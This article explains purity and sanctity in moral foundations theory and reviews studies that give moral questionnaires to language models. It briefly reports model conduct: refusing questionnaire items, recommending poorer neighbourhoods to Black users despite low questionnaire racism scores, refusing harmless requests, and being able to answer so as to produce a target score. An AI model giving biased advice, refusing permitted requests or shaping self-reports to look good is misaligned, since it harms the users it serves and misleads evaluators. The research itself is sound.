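# Purity and Sanctity in the Moral Profiles of Language Models

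## Purity in human morality and how psychologists measure it

Purity, which psychologists also call sanctity, is the moral concern with degradation, contamination, chastity, self-control and the sacred. People who feel it strongly will condemn an act that injures nobody because they find it filthy, unnatural or an offence against God. Psychologists use questionnaires to measure how strongly people hold this concern. More recently, researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models. The models' answers often give purity less weight than people's do, though some results show the opposite.

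Many people call some acts wrong even when it is hard to name a victim. For example, a family cooks and eats its dog after a car kills it, someone scrubs the toilet with the national flag, or two adults sleep together before marriage in a town where most people prize virginity. The dog was already dead, the flag belonged to the person who ruined it, and both members of the couple consented. Many other people consider these acts distasteful, or nobody's business, rather than wrong.

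### From the ethic of divinity to moral foundations

For a long time, most psychologists would have treated concerns about purity as matters of custom or taste. The most cited definition of morality, from the psychologist Elliot Turiel in 1983, covers only judgements about justice, rights and welfare. Turiel based it on the liberal political philosophy of Kant, Mill and Rawls. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, object that this definition leaves out the central concerns of conservatives and of people in many non-Western cultures.

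Much of the evidence for that objection came from India. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and colleagues reported in 1987 that Brahmins thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair during the ten days after his father's death. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) explains that both acts break rules about "death pollution". (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, the kind of society that psychologists have studied most.) In 1997 Shweder's group sorted the world's moral ideas into three ethics: autonomy, which concerns the rights and welfare of individuals; community, which concerns duty, obedience and group cohesion; and divinity, which concerns purity, sanctity and the restraint of bodily appetites. The group considered Western elites unusual in relying on autonomy alone.

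In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) had meanwhile tested the point with stories about acts that offend people but hurt no one. The story of the flag in the toilet is one of theirs, and the one about the dead pet dog appears in Haidt's doctoral dissertation, *Moral Judgment, Affect, and Culture*. They told the stories to 360 adults and children of high and low social class in Brazil and the United States. College students at elite universities treated the acts as matters of convention or personal preference, while most other participants, especially in Brazil, treated them as moral wrongs. Judgments therefore differed by social class as well as by country, and only a rather narrow group gave the permissive answer.

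The study also found that, among participants who moralized, emotional reactions to a story predicted the verdict better than beliefs about its harmfulness did. This suggests that their condemnation did not come mainly from concerns about harm, such as a suspicion that eating the dog would make the family ill. Some psychologists still hold that purity judgements are judgements of harm.

Haidt and Craig Joseph built a general theory on this work in 2004. They compared lists of virtues from many cultures and eras with evolutionary accounts of human and primate social life, looking for moral concerns that were widespread and already had a plausible published evolutionary explanation. Care for the vulnerable matched research on empathy and attachment, fairness matched research on reciprocal altruism, loyalty and authority matched research on coalitions and primate hierarchies, and purity matched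 research on disgust and sensitivity to contamination. They named the theory moral foundations theory. It holds that moral judgement rests on these distinct kinds of intuition. The foundations are innate only in a loose sense, because experience revises the moral tendencies that people inherit. One society may therefore build elaborate rules about food, sex and mourning on the purity foundation, while another builds very few.

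Graham and colleagues call care and fairness the individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. They call loyalty, authority and purity the binding foundations, because they hold groups together. Although purity rules also govern private acts, they argue that these rules mark the boundary between one group and its neighbours, and curb lust, hunger and greed by cultivating a more spiritual frame of mind.

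### Two questionnaires

Psychologists usually measure purity with the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (MFQ-30; Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008), which has 30 scored questions, six for each foundation. In the first half, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). In the second half, they rate how much they agree with moral statements, again from 0 to 5. Two extra questions are not scored. One of them, about whether someone was good at maths, is there only to catch people who are not paying attention. The six answers for a foundation add up to a score between 0 and 30, which researchers often divide by six to get an average between 0 and 5.

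The purity items cover varied concerns. The three in the relevance half are whether someone violated "standards of purity and decency", whether someone did something disgusting, and whether someone acted in a way that God would approve of. In the agreement half, respondents say whether people should avoid disgusting acts, even harmless ones, whether some acts are wrong for being "unnatural", and whether chastity is "an important and valuable virtue". A devout person who is not easily disgusted and an easily disgusted atheist who distrusts the unnatural could get the same total by endorsing different items.

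Atari and colleagues gave the MFQ-30 to 840 people in the United States and India and calculated the internal consistency of each scale, which approaches 1 when people who score high on one item also score high on the rest. Purity had the highest consistency of the five scales at 0.86, compared with 0.66 for care and 0.64 for fairness. Despite any philosophical differences between God, chastity and disgust, people in this sample who cared about one tended to care about the others.

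The questionnaire has two better-founded weaknesses. First, it relies on self-report. Graham and colleagues concede that people's ratings of relevance need not match how they actually judge cases, and they regard the ratings as people's theories about their own morality. Second, it works poorly across cultures. Earlier work that Atari and colleagues review found that scores on a 20-item version were not comparable across 27 countries, and researchers in Iran had trouble translating the item about unnatural acts.

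Atari and colleagues therefore wrote a replacement, the MFQ-2. They started with 116 new statements, tested successive versions on people in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China and then in 19 other nations, and ended with 36. The MFQ-2 splits fairness into equality (everyone gets the same) and proportionality (people get what their work or merit deserves), which makes six foundations of six items each. It has no relevance half. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well), and the foundation score is the average. Raw scores from the two questionnaires can't be compared directly, because 2.5 is the midpoint of the MFQ-30 scale but below the midpoint of the MFQ-2 scale.

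The purity items changed too, and no longer include God's approval or direct questions about disgust. Half of the new items concern sex: the value of chastity, admiration for people who remain virgins until marriage, and unease about an acquaintance with an unusual but harmless fetish. The other half cover the body as a temple, natural medicines, and foul language.

The sexual items also have the strongest statistical ties to purity. Atari and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which groups items whose answers rise and fall together and gives each item a loading, roughly the strength of its tie to the group. The chastity item loads on purity at 0.84, the virginity item at 0.79 and the fetish item at 0.48. The remaining items load between 0.21 and 0.29, below the conventional cutoff of 0.30, and the temple item is tied more strongly to authority (0.37) than to purity (0.21). A high purity score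 on the MFQ-2 therefore reflects, to a considerable extent, conservative views about sex.

### The vignettes

People can endorse a principle but seldom apply it, so a third instrument, the Moral Foundations Vignettes (2015), measures judgments of acts instead. It contains 132 one-sentence scenes, each beginning with "You see" and describing someone's act. Of these acts, 116 violate a moral foundation and 16 are merely odd, such as drinking a whole cup of coffee with a stirring spoon. The set adds a sixth foundation, liberty, and calls purity "sanctity." Respondents rate how wrong each act is, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely), and then choose the main reason from a list. The developers kept a scene only if at least 60% of respondents chose the intended foundation and fewer than 20% chose any one of the others.

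Seventeen scenes violate purity. In these, a family eats its dead dog, a man has sex with a frozen chicken and then cooks it, a morgue worker eats pizza off a corpse, and two first cousins marry. The average ratings range from 3.4, for a teenager who urinates in a crowded wave pool, to 1.5, for a single man who orders an inflatable doll that resembles his secretary. About a quarter of respondents said the man with the doll had done nothing morally wrong. Not all the scenes are victimless. In one, a student secretly uses a stranger's toothbrush, and 13% of respondents gave harm as the main reason it was wrong.

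All 17 scenes involve physical disgust, and none involves a sacred object. The developers left out desecration because a flag or a cross may be sacred to someone for reasons that have little to do with purity. A patriot's anger at the flag in the toilet, for example, could just as well come from loyalty.

The three instruments overlap less than their common label suggests, as a comparison of their purity items by theme makes plain.

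| Theme | MFQ-30 | MFQ-2 | Vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | Two items, one of which specifies that nobody suffers harm | None directly | All 17 scenes |
| God and the sacred | God's approval | The body as a temple | None |
| Chastity and sex | Chastity as a virtue | Chastity, virginity, a harmless fetish | Many scenes, among them public promiscuity and cousin marriage |
| Naturalness | Acts that are wrong because unnatural | Natural over synthetic medicine | No scene specifically about it |
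| Decency and self-control | Standards of purity and decency | Foul language | A student who drinks until she vomits, for example |

The choice of instrument can even reverse the ranking of the foundations. On the MFQ-30, purity is the foundation that politically moderate Americans endorse least. But the online panel that first rated the vignettes, which had equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives, judged purity violations the most wrong, at 2.8 on average against 2.0 for loyalty. Part of this reflects the choice of vignettes. Several purity vignettes involve corpses, while several loyalty vignettes amount to praising a rival school, and the developers did not match the two sets for severity. Still, people can give purity a low score as a principle and judge particular acts harshly. In a second sample of about 500 people, those who scored higher on MFQ-30 purity also judged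 the purity vignettes more severely, so the two measures are related.

### Who scores high and who scores low

Liberals and conservatives in the United States differ in how much they value purity. Graham and colleagues compared the two groups in four studies. They collected ratings of moral relevance, recorded agreement with statements and reactions to scenarios, asked how much money people would want to break a taboo, and counted moral words in sermons from liberal and conservative churches. In every study, liberals relied on care and fairness more than on loyalty, authority and purity, while conservatives relied on all five more evenly. The first study is a poor guide to national averages because it sampled international volunteers from a research website, and its 902 liberals far outnumbered its 264 conservatives. The direction of the difference is still secure, since Graham, Nosek and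 Haidt (2012) also found that conservatives endorsed purity more than liberals did among 2,212 participants in the United States.

According to the scoring sheet of the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, the average politically moderate American scores 20.2 out of 30 on care, 20.5 on fairness, 16.0 on loyalty, 16.5 on authority and 12.6 on purity. Liberals generally score a bit higher on care and fairness and much lower on the other three, while conservatives generally show the opposite pattern. Any claim that somebody underweights purity therefore depends on the comparison group, since a purity score of 8 would look low beside the moderate average but might be quite ordinary for a liberal.

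Purity scores also differ widely between countries. Atari and colleagues gave the MFQ-2 items to 3,902 people in 19 nations, about 200 in each, with quotas for age, gender and political orientation. The United States was not among the 19. Egypt had the highest purity average and Ireland the lowest. The selection below shows purity and care scores on the scale from 1 to 5.

| Nation | Purity | Care | Care minus purity |
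|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.19 | 4.38 | 0.19 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.98 | 4.24 | 0.26 |
| Nigeria | 3.80 | 4.32 | 0.52 |
| Russia | 3.25 | 3.96 | 0.71 |
| France | 3.09 | 4.08 | 0.99 |
| Japan | 2.63 | 3.03 | 0.40 |
| New Zealand | 2.58 | 3.84 | 1.26 |
| Ireland | 2.51 | 4.01 | 1.50 |

Japan's average purity score is nearly as low as Ireland's, but Japanese respondents gave low ratings to every foundation, and their care and purity scores are close together. Irish respondents rated care about as highly as Russian respondents did, but rated purity far lower than care. A low purity score may therefore mean that people care little about purity in particular or that they tend to avoid high ratings in general, and researchers can tell which only by looking at the scores on the other foundations.

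Atari and colleagues also related each foundation to a measure of cultural distance from the United States. Purity correlated most strongly with distance, at 0.43, and no other foundation exceeded 0.25. Purity was even more closely related to religion. Muslims averaged 3.94 on purity, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45, and religious affiliation accounted for about 46% of the variation in purity scores, against 8% for care. Politics mattered less in this international sample than the American studies might suggest. When the researchers predicted people's place on a left–right scale from all six foundations together, purity had a small coefficient (0.13) compared with authority (0.55) and equality (−0.57, so that people who valued equality stood further left). Women scored higher than men on purity, but by less than a tenth of a point.

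Country averages for purity call for more caution than those for the other foundations. Atari and colleagues tested whether people with the same underlying level of concern answer an item the same way whatever country they live in. Researchers usually tolerate failures in up to a quarter of the item parameters. The other foundations passed, but purity had failures in 39.5% of its intercepts, which represent how high people rate an item at a given level of concern. Answers to the statement about the body as a temple were the least comparable across countries. Wording could easily explain a gap of a tenth of a point, such as the one between Japan and Ireland, but the gap between Egypt and Ireland is surely too big for that.

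The division into individualizing and binding foundations also varies by country. In American data, care and fairness clearly form one cluster and loyalty, authority and purity another. Atari and colleagues looked for clusters in each of the 19 nations and found two in only three: Ireland, New Zealand and Peru. In Peru, equality clustered with purity, which the theory does not predict. In the other 16 nations, all six foundations formed a single cluster.

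### How a language model is made

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They take a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and run it over huge numbers of web pages, books and other texts. At each step they adjust the numbers so that the network gives a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which can continue a sermon or an obscene joke equally fluently and has no consistent style. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant. People write example answers to typical user requests, and developers train the model to imitate them. Paid raters then compare alternative answers to the same request and pick the better one. Other language models now do some of this work under written guidelines. Developers use these choices to train a separate reward model,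 which scores answers by estimating how much raters would like them. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers earn higher scores. An assistant's low purity score could therefore come from the text it learned from, the example answers, or the raters' preferences.

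## How a moral questionnaire is given to a language model

A person who fills in the MFQ-30 sees all the questions on one form, circles a number for each and can look back at earlier answers. Researchers have to adapt this procedure for a language model, and small choices in how they do so can change a purity score by several points. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026), a study from the University of Oslo, illustrates most of these choices and the problems they cause. Andersen and Dichas gave the Norwegian version to six models and compared the results with the answers of 1,282 Norwegians, whom a polling firm had surveyed through a web panel in September 2021.

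The six models were Gemma 4 from Google, three Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and two NorMistral models that specialise in Norwegian. Their developers publish the models' weights, so Andersen and Dichas could run them on their own computer and examine their internal workings. All six are small, and the largest commercial assistants might handle the format better.

### One question per conversation

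The researcher opens a new conversation for each question, gives the model an instruction, the question and its answer options, and asks for a single number. This keeps earlier answers from influencing later ones, but it also removes the correlations between answers that psychologists rely on. Among the Norwegian respondents, purity scores correlated at 0.64 with loyalty and 0.65 with authority. Andersen and Dichas could not check whether the models' answers were correlated in the same way, because the models answered each question without seeing their earlier answers. They also tried showing all the questions at once. Gemma 4 gave usable answers to 27 of 32 questions, and to only 19 when they reversed the answer scale, while the Qwen models gave no usable answers.

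Models often decline to answer. They may say that an AI system has no country to be proud of, or reply with a paragraph instead of a number. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) added strict instructions to reduce refusals. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gave seven questionnaires, including the MFQ-30, to nine models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers repeated each question until they got a valid answer, up to five times. After five attempts, 21.67% of the purity questions remained unanswered, compared with less than 3.4% of the questions about sadistic impulses or social dominance.

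These gaps affect the scores because Shao and colleagues averaged whatever answers remained. If a model never answers the question about God's approval, its purity score covers only disgust, chastity, decency and nature, so it doesn't measure quite the same thing as a human score. Retrying can also hide refusals, since a question counts as answered even if the model refused it four times before giving a number.

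Researchers have begun to vary such choices deliberately. In *QSTN*, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) built software that lets a researcher change how the questionnaire is presented, how the prompt is worded and how the answer is produced, and then see which results stay the same. Andersen and Dichas took their set-up from *QSTN*.

### From probabilities to a purity score

There are two common ways to turn a model's output into a number. The more obvious is to let the model write its answer, extract the digit, repeat the question several times and average the digits. Andersen and Dichas started with a single written answer per question, but a NorMistral model wrote Norwegian prose instead of a digit, and the smallest Qwen model mostly repeated the same digit.

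They then switched to reading the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Andersen and Dichas ended each prompt with "Svar:", Norwegian for "Answer:", and looked up the probabilities of the digits 1 to 6 at that position. They ignored every other token and rescaled the six probabilities so that they added up to one. If p_k is the probability of answer k, the expected score for the question is

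E = Σ k · p_k = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅ + 6·p₆

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05 to the answers 1 to 6. Its expected score is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.60 + 1.60 + 1.00 + 0.30 = 3.75. Six purity questions with these probabilities would give a total score of 22.5. The Norwegian version numbers its answers from 1 to 6, so foundation scores run from 6 to 36, with a midpoint of 21. Subtracting 6 converts a score to the original scale of 0 to 30, where 22.5 becomes 16.5.

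Sampling takes many runs to approach the same figure. With the probabilities above, the total from one sampled run of six questions has a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, and averaging ten runs cuts that to about 0.9. The result also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most likely token. Repeated sampling converges on 22.5 at a temperature of 1, but at zero the model always picks 4, so the total is 24.

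Many commercial providers don't reveal token probabilities. Rescaling the probabilities also hides refusals, because the calculation still produces a score when a model gives the digits a combined probability of 2% and the opening of a refusal 98%. Jung and colleagues instead took the answer from the model's written text, because earlier research had found text answers more reliable than first-token probabilities.

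Without "Svar:" at the end of the prompt, NorMistral-7B almost always answered 1, apparently as a default. Andersen and Dichas tried four endings on two of the models and found that the ranking of the foundations stayed broadly the same, although purity moved by about one rank in NorMistral-7B. The scores shifted with the wording, so a difference of a point or two between studies may come from the prompt.

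### Answers that ignore the question

A model that gave all six digits equal probability, whatever the question, would average 3.5 per question and score 21 on every foundation. The Norwegian respondents averaged 20.0 on purity, 21.6 on loyalty and 22.0 on authority. The model would therefore score within one point of the Norwegian average on three of the five foundations, even though its answers did not depend on the questions.

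To catch this, Andersen and Dichas used the questionnaire's two unscored control questions. An attentive respondent should give a low answer to the first and a high answer to the second. A model's pass rate is the probability that it answers 3 or less on the first and 4 or more on the second. Answering without regard to the content would give a pass rate of 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. The researchers required a pass rate of 92.2%, the share of human respondents who met the same rule.

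Gemma 4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B passed the attention check, while Qwen2.5-1.5B and both NorMistral models failed. No result in any condition fell between 37.2% and 93.8%, so any pass mark between those values would have given the same outcome. The failing models' profiles lay close to the human average on every foundation, so a study without the check could easily have reported them as the best aligned of the six.

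Andersen and Dichas repeated the questionnaire with the scale reversed, so that 1 stood for the strongest agreement and 6 for the weakest, and converted the answers back. A model that understands the labels should get the same scores both times. But Qwen3-8B's pass rate fell from 99% to about 30%, which suggests that it had been responding to the position of the digits more than to their meaning. Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B still passed, but their scores changed considerably. Andersen and Dichas could not tell which direction was more accurate, so they reported the average of the two.

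The problem also occurs in other languages and in larger models. Jung and colleagues reversed the answer options for 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the share of MFQ-30 answers that stayed the same ranged from 0.40 to 0.72. An answer that moved by a single step counted as changed, so these figures make the effect look larger than the shift in average scores would. Shao and colleagues compared two wordings of the instructions and found that MFQ-30 scores changed more than those of any other questionnaire they used. But they ran one wording in April 2026 and the other in June, so model updates in between may explain part of the change.

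### Two senses of underweighting

When human and model scores are on the same scale, the claim that models underweight purity can mean two things. Absolute underweighting means the model's purity score is lower than the comparison group's. Relative underweighting means the gap between purity and the individualizing foundations, care and fairness, is larger in the model than in the group. In the Norwegian sample, care averaged 26.7, fairness 27.0 and purity 20.0, so the human gap is the mean of care and fairness minus purity, or 26.85 − 20.0 = 6.85 points.

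With the scale in its normal direction, Gemma 4 scored 34.7 on care, 34.7 on fairness and 24.7 on purity. Its purity score was nearly five points above the human average, yet the gap between purity and the other two was 10 points. A model can also have a low purity score and a small gap if it gives low ratings to everything, as the Japanese respondents tended to do in the international study by Atari and colleagues.

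| Respondent | Average of care and fairness | Purity | Gap | Absolute underweighting | Relative underweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian sample | 26.85 | 20.0 | 6.85 | – | – |
| Gemma 4, normal scale | 34.7 | 24.7 | 10.0 | No | Yes |
| Invented model with low ratings throughout | 21.0 | 16.0 | 5.0 | Yes | No |
| Invented model that is low on purity only | 27.0 | 15.0 | 12.0 | Yes | Yes |

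A model can therefore underweight purity relative to other moral concerns without lacking concern for purity. Gemma 4's care and fairness scores were inflated to near the ceiling of 36, and that alone widened the gap between them and its purity score. Correcting this model would be a different task from correcting one that scored 15 on purity and matched people on everything else.

Averaging the scores from the two scale directions changes Gemma 4's results again. Its purity score is then close to the human average, while its care and fairness scores, 33.0 and 33.3, are about six points above the human averages. Gemma 4 still underweights purity relative to care and fairness, but its apparent agreement with humans on purity exists only in the average of the two runs.

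Qwen3-14B did not underweight purity in either sense. It averaged 26.7 on purity, more than one human standard deviation above the Norwegian mean, and its care and fairness scores rose less than Gemma 4's. Its purity score reached the level of the individualizing foundations, whereas people rank purity well below them. Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern in the one scale direction it could handle. The only two models in this small group that passed the attention check in both directions therefore differ in whether they underweight purity.

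### Distance from the human profile

Andersen and Dichas also wanted one number for how closely a model's whole profile matched the Norwegian one. They used the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a profile lies from the human average while allowing for how people's scores vary together:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of the model's five foundation scores, μ is the list of human averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each foundation varies and how strongly each pair rises and falls together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to departures from the human average in directions where people often differ and more weight in directions where they rarely do.

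For example, authority and purity scores correlate at 0.65. On those two foundations alone, a model one standard deviation above the human average on both has a d² of 2/(1 + 0.65), or about 1.2, while a model one standard deviation above on purity and one below on authority has a d² of 2/(1 − 0.65), or about 5.7. Both models are equally far from the average on each foundation, but the second has a larger d² because few Norwegians combine high purity with low authority.

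Averaged over the two scale directions, Gemma 4's profile had a d² of 3.65 and Qwen3-14B's had one of 6.26. With five scores, the average respondent in a sample has a squared distance of about 5 from the sample's own centre, so Gemma 4's profile is nearer the Norwegian average than a typical Norwegian's is, and Qwen3-14B's is slightly farther away. Reversing the scale also made a large difference here, lowering d² from 5.42 to 2.80 for Gemma 4 and from 8.98 to 4.42 for Qwen3-14B. Averaging the two profiles makes a model look somewhat closer to the Norwegian average, because the distance of an averaged profile can never exceed the average of the two distances.

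A low d² is weaker evidence of human-like morality than it may seem. The human averages and correlations that Andersen and Dichas report imply that a model that ignored every question and scored 21 on each foundation would have a d² of about 3.8, which is close to Gemma 4's and much lower than Qwen3-14B's. The measure is informative only for models that have passed the attention check. Even for those models, d² can be low despite a large disagreement with humans about purity if scores on the other foundations shift in the same direction.

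### Persona prompts and activation steering

All the scores so far are default profiles, from models that were not told to answer as anyone in particular. Andersen and Dichas next tested how easily they could change these profiles by adding a short persona prompt before each question. One persona cared above all about suffering and fair treatment. Another valued loyalty, tradition and respect for institutions, though its description didn't mention God, chastity or disgust.

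The researchers measured the effect by adding the rise in the binding foundations under the traditional persona to the rise in care and fairness under the other persona. Out of a possible 60 points, the total was 32.6 for Gemma 4, 21.9 for Qwen3-14B and 20.0 for Qwen3-8B. Qwen2.5-1.5B and NorMistral-7B moved by less than two points. A model's default profile is evidently only one of many it can produce.

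A third persona described an adult Norwegian taking a survey, who grew up in a Nordic welfare state and holds moderate moral views typical of the country. It gave no information about how Norwegians score. With this persona, d² fell from 3.65 to 2.05 for Gemma 4 and from 6.26 to 2.37 for Qwen3-14B. For Qwen3-8B, with the scale in its normal direction only, d² fell from 11.59 to 2.69.

Andersen and Dichas find this striking because the models had no access to the survey data. But the word "moderate" in the persona may explain at least part of the result. The Norwegian averages for care and fairness lie almost exactly halfway between Gemma 4's default scores and the middle of the scale, so any instruction that made the model less emphatic would bring it closer to Norwegians. Comparing the result with a persona for a moderate person from another country would help show how much of it depends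 on the persona being Norwegian.

The persona also raised Qwen3-8B's pass rate on the reversed scale from about 30% to about 98%. Without a persona, this model had no stable profile for the questionnaire to measure.

Activation steering alters the calculation inside a model, whereas a persona prompt alters the text the model receives. A model processes text in layers, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. Andersen and Dichas ran two opposed sentences through a model, one about never betraying family, group and country and one about betraying them without hesitation. They averaged the activations at layer 15 for each sentence, subtracted one average from the other, and added five times the difference to that layer's output while the model answered the questionnaire. Subtracting the difference instead should push the model the other way.

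The method failed to move one foundation at a time. Pushing Gemma 4 towards loyalty raised its loyalty score by 5.7 points, but authority rose by more than 8 and purity by 5.9, while care fell from 34.7 to 27.0. Pushing it towards betrayal also raised loyalty, by 1.0. This second push reduced Gemma 4's d² to 1.87, lower than the Norwegian persona achieved, even though its purity score of 26.3 was further from the human average than before. The other scores had shifted in ways that made the whole profile look more plausible for a person.

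Qwen3-14B broke down when the pair of sentences was about the binding foundations in general, scoring about 7 on everything, near the minimum of 6. By the definitions above, this is severe absolute underweighting with no relative underweighting, but it clearly isn't evidence about morality. Andersen and Dichas used only one pair of sentences for each direction, one layer, and a strength they had chosen on NorMistral-7B, so a more careful version might do better.

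### Do the scores predict what models do?

A purity score would be most useful if it predicted how a model behaves when someone asks it for help. People's purity scores track their judgements of the vignettes, but whether the same is true of models has to be tested separately. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *Large Language Model Psychometrics* and reported a gap between the principles that models endorse and their judgements of cases under moral foundations theory.

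Jung and colleagues compared models' answers to the MFQ-30 with the moral advice they gave. For purity, the researchers collected posts from Reddit advice forums that resembled the questionnaire's items, had GPT-4o rewrite them as short dilemmas, and kept 44 after a manual check. In one, a family friend with a strong body odour refuses to shower regularly, and advice to confront her counts as favouring purity. The models gave advice on each dilemma, and GPT-4o judged which course of action the advice supported. Its judgements matched those of two human annotators in 88% of a sample of 100 answers.

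A model's score on a moral foundation, such as purity, did not reliably predict how much of its advice favoured that foundation. Across models, the correlation was at best weakly positive for each of the five foundations, and negative for some. Yet the same scores correlated with scores on other questionnaires much as human scores do. Models that scored higher on authority, for instance, also scored higher on benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection. Agreement between questionnaires is therefore poor evidence that either one predicts behaviour.

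The study found no evidence that purity scores predict advice, but it doesn't show that they can't. One small model, Gemma 3 1B, favoured purity in 39% of the dilemmas, while the other 15 all fell between 45% and 57%. A model's figure typically varied by two to five percentage points from run to run. Such small differences would make the ranking hard to predict even with a good questionnaire. Confronting a smelly friend is also a doubtful test of sanctity, since a person might do it out of kindness or discomfort.

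Jung and colleagues have stronger evidence on racism because the models differed far more. When recommending neighbourhoods to people moving to large American cities, several models recommended markedly poorer ones to Black users than to white users. The models that did this most tended to have the lowest racism scores on the questionnaire. They suggest that blunt questions about sensitive topics trigger safety training that ordinary requests do not.

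Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, reached a similar conclusion using questionnaires on personality and on basic human values such as benevolence, tradition and power, rather than the MFQ-30. They gave these questionnaires to eight open models. They then calculated the probability each model assigned to five possible replies to each of 104 real requests for help or advice. Human raters had previously linked the replies to particular values and traits. Two versions of the values questionnaire ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between a questionnaire and the probabilities of the replies was only about 0.3. People's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with, so the replies could reveal values.

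The wording seems to be part of the explanation. Questionnaire items usually contain words that reveal what they measure, and the models in the study could name the value or trait behind most items but almost never the one behind a realistic reply. When Song and colleagues reworded the personality items to make their purpose less obvious, the models' answers to items about the same trait became less consistent. Persona prompts shifted the models' answers on the values questionnaires, but those shifts did not carry over to the replies in any human-like way.

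A language model's answers can fail to match its behaviour even when the questionnaire isn't borrowed from human psychology. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. The answers were highly reliable, but their average correlation with how 151 people rated the models' behaviour was only 0.09. Verbosity was the main exception, at 0.40.

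Even so, the models have stable habits of answering. More than 80% of the time, Shao and colleagues could identify which of nine models had produced a set of answers, when guessing would have succeeded about 11% of the time. It is unclear whether the models' habits on purity questions extend beyond questionnaires, so low scores alone can't show that a model will neglect purity when it advises a religious user.

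### Have models memorized the questionnaires?

The MFQ-30 has been online since 2008, along with its scoring key and hundreds of papers about its results. A model's training data may include all of this. If so, its answers could reproduce that material instead of reflecting how it treats moral questions in general.

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires. They gave each model the name of a questionnaire and the number of an item, asked for the exact wording and scored how close in meaning the reply was to the real item. For the MFQ, the average similarity was 0.17. Plainly describing the relevant foundation would have scored 0.30, so most models did worse than someone who knew the theory but had never seen the items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception. It refused about 97% of the requests,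 but the few items it supplied were nearly perfect.

The models did better when Han and colleagues showed them an item with its most important word missing. On average, the models supplied the right word 35% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 81% of the time. These results are harder to interpret because a good reader can guess some of the words from context. Overall, memorization appears weaker for the MFQ than for the most popular questionnaires on personality and values.

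Jung and colleagues' results also make it unlikely that the scores come from verbatim memory of the questionnaire. They wrote new versions of all 30 items, which no model could have seen in training, and compared each model's answers to the new and original versions. Depending on the model, 41% to 85% of the answers stayed the same. Most models were about as consistent as the 144 people who answered both versions.

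Given the list of five foundations, the models matched MFQ items to the right one with an average F1 score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.2. They could do this without having memorized the items, because a statement praising chastity clearly belongs under purity rather than care, fairness, loyalty or authority. When Han and colleagues asked for answers that would produce a particular score, the models missed the target by an average of 0.68 points per item, compared with 2.17 for random answers.

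A model can usually tell when a question is about purity and can answer in a way that produces a desired score. Han and colleagues did not test whether models do this without being asked. Song and colleagues found that questionnaire answers leaned towards socially approved traits such as benevolence and agreeableness. It is less clear whether this tendency would raise or lower a purity score. A model might endorse chastity as a virtue because the word "virtue" prompts agreement, or reject it because its training favours tolerance in private matters.

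## What models answer on moral questionnaires

### Early models that resembled conservatives

An early study found models whose default answers were most like those of conservatives. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) gave the MFQ-30 to Google's PaLM and four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (Babbage, Curie, DaVinci2 and DaVinci3). They asked each model every question 50 times and kept the most common answer. They compared these answers with published averages for liberals, moderates and conservatives in three samples: anonymous volunteers from a research website, American college students and South Korean college students.

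The distance between a model and a group is the sum of the absolute differences between the model's score and the group's average on each of the five foundations, which are scored from 0 to 5. DaVinci2's distance from the anonymous conservatives was 1.230, or about a quarter of a point per foundation.

| Comparison group | Distance from DaVinci2 | Distance from DaVinci3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous liberals | 4.033 | 4.033 |
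| Anonymous conservatives | 1.230 | 2.770 |
| American student liberals | 4.833 | 3.866 |
| American student conservatives | 2.567 | 2.900 |
| South Korean student liberals | 3.533 | 1.833 |
| South Korean student conservatives | 2.567 | 2.066 |

In the anonymous sample, DaVinci3, the later engine, was further from the conservatives than the earlier engine was, but no closer to the liberals. In the two student samples it was closer to the liberals, and much closer in South Korea. PaLM was closest to the South Korean conservatives, at a distance of 0.900, with the South Korean moderates almost as close at 0.933.

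These results don't establish whether the models underweighted purity, because the distance combines all five foundations and Abdulhai and colleagues show the purity scores only in charts. They report that DaVinci2 rated care and fairness highest and authority lowest, with a smaller spread between foundations than liberals show. The small spread made the model look conservative, but there was no attention check like the one in the Norwegian study, so it could also mean that the answers had little to do with the questions.

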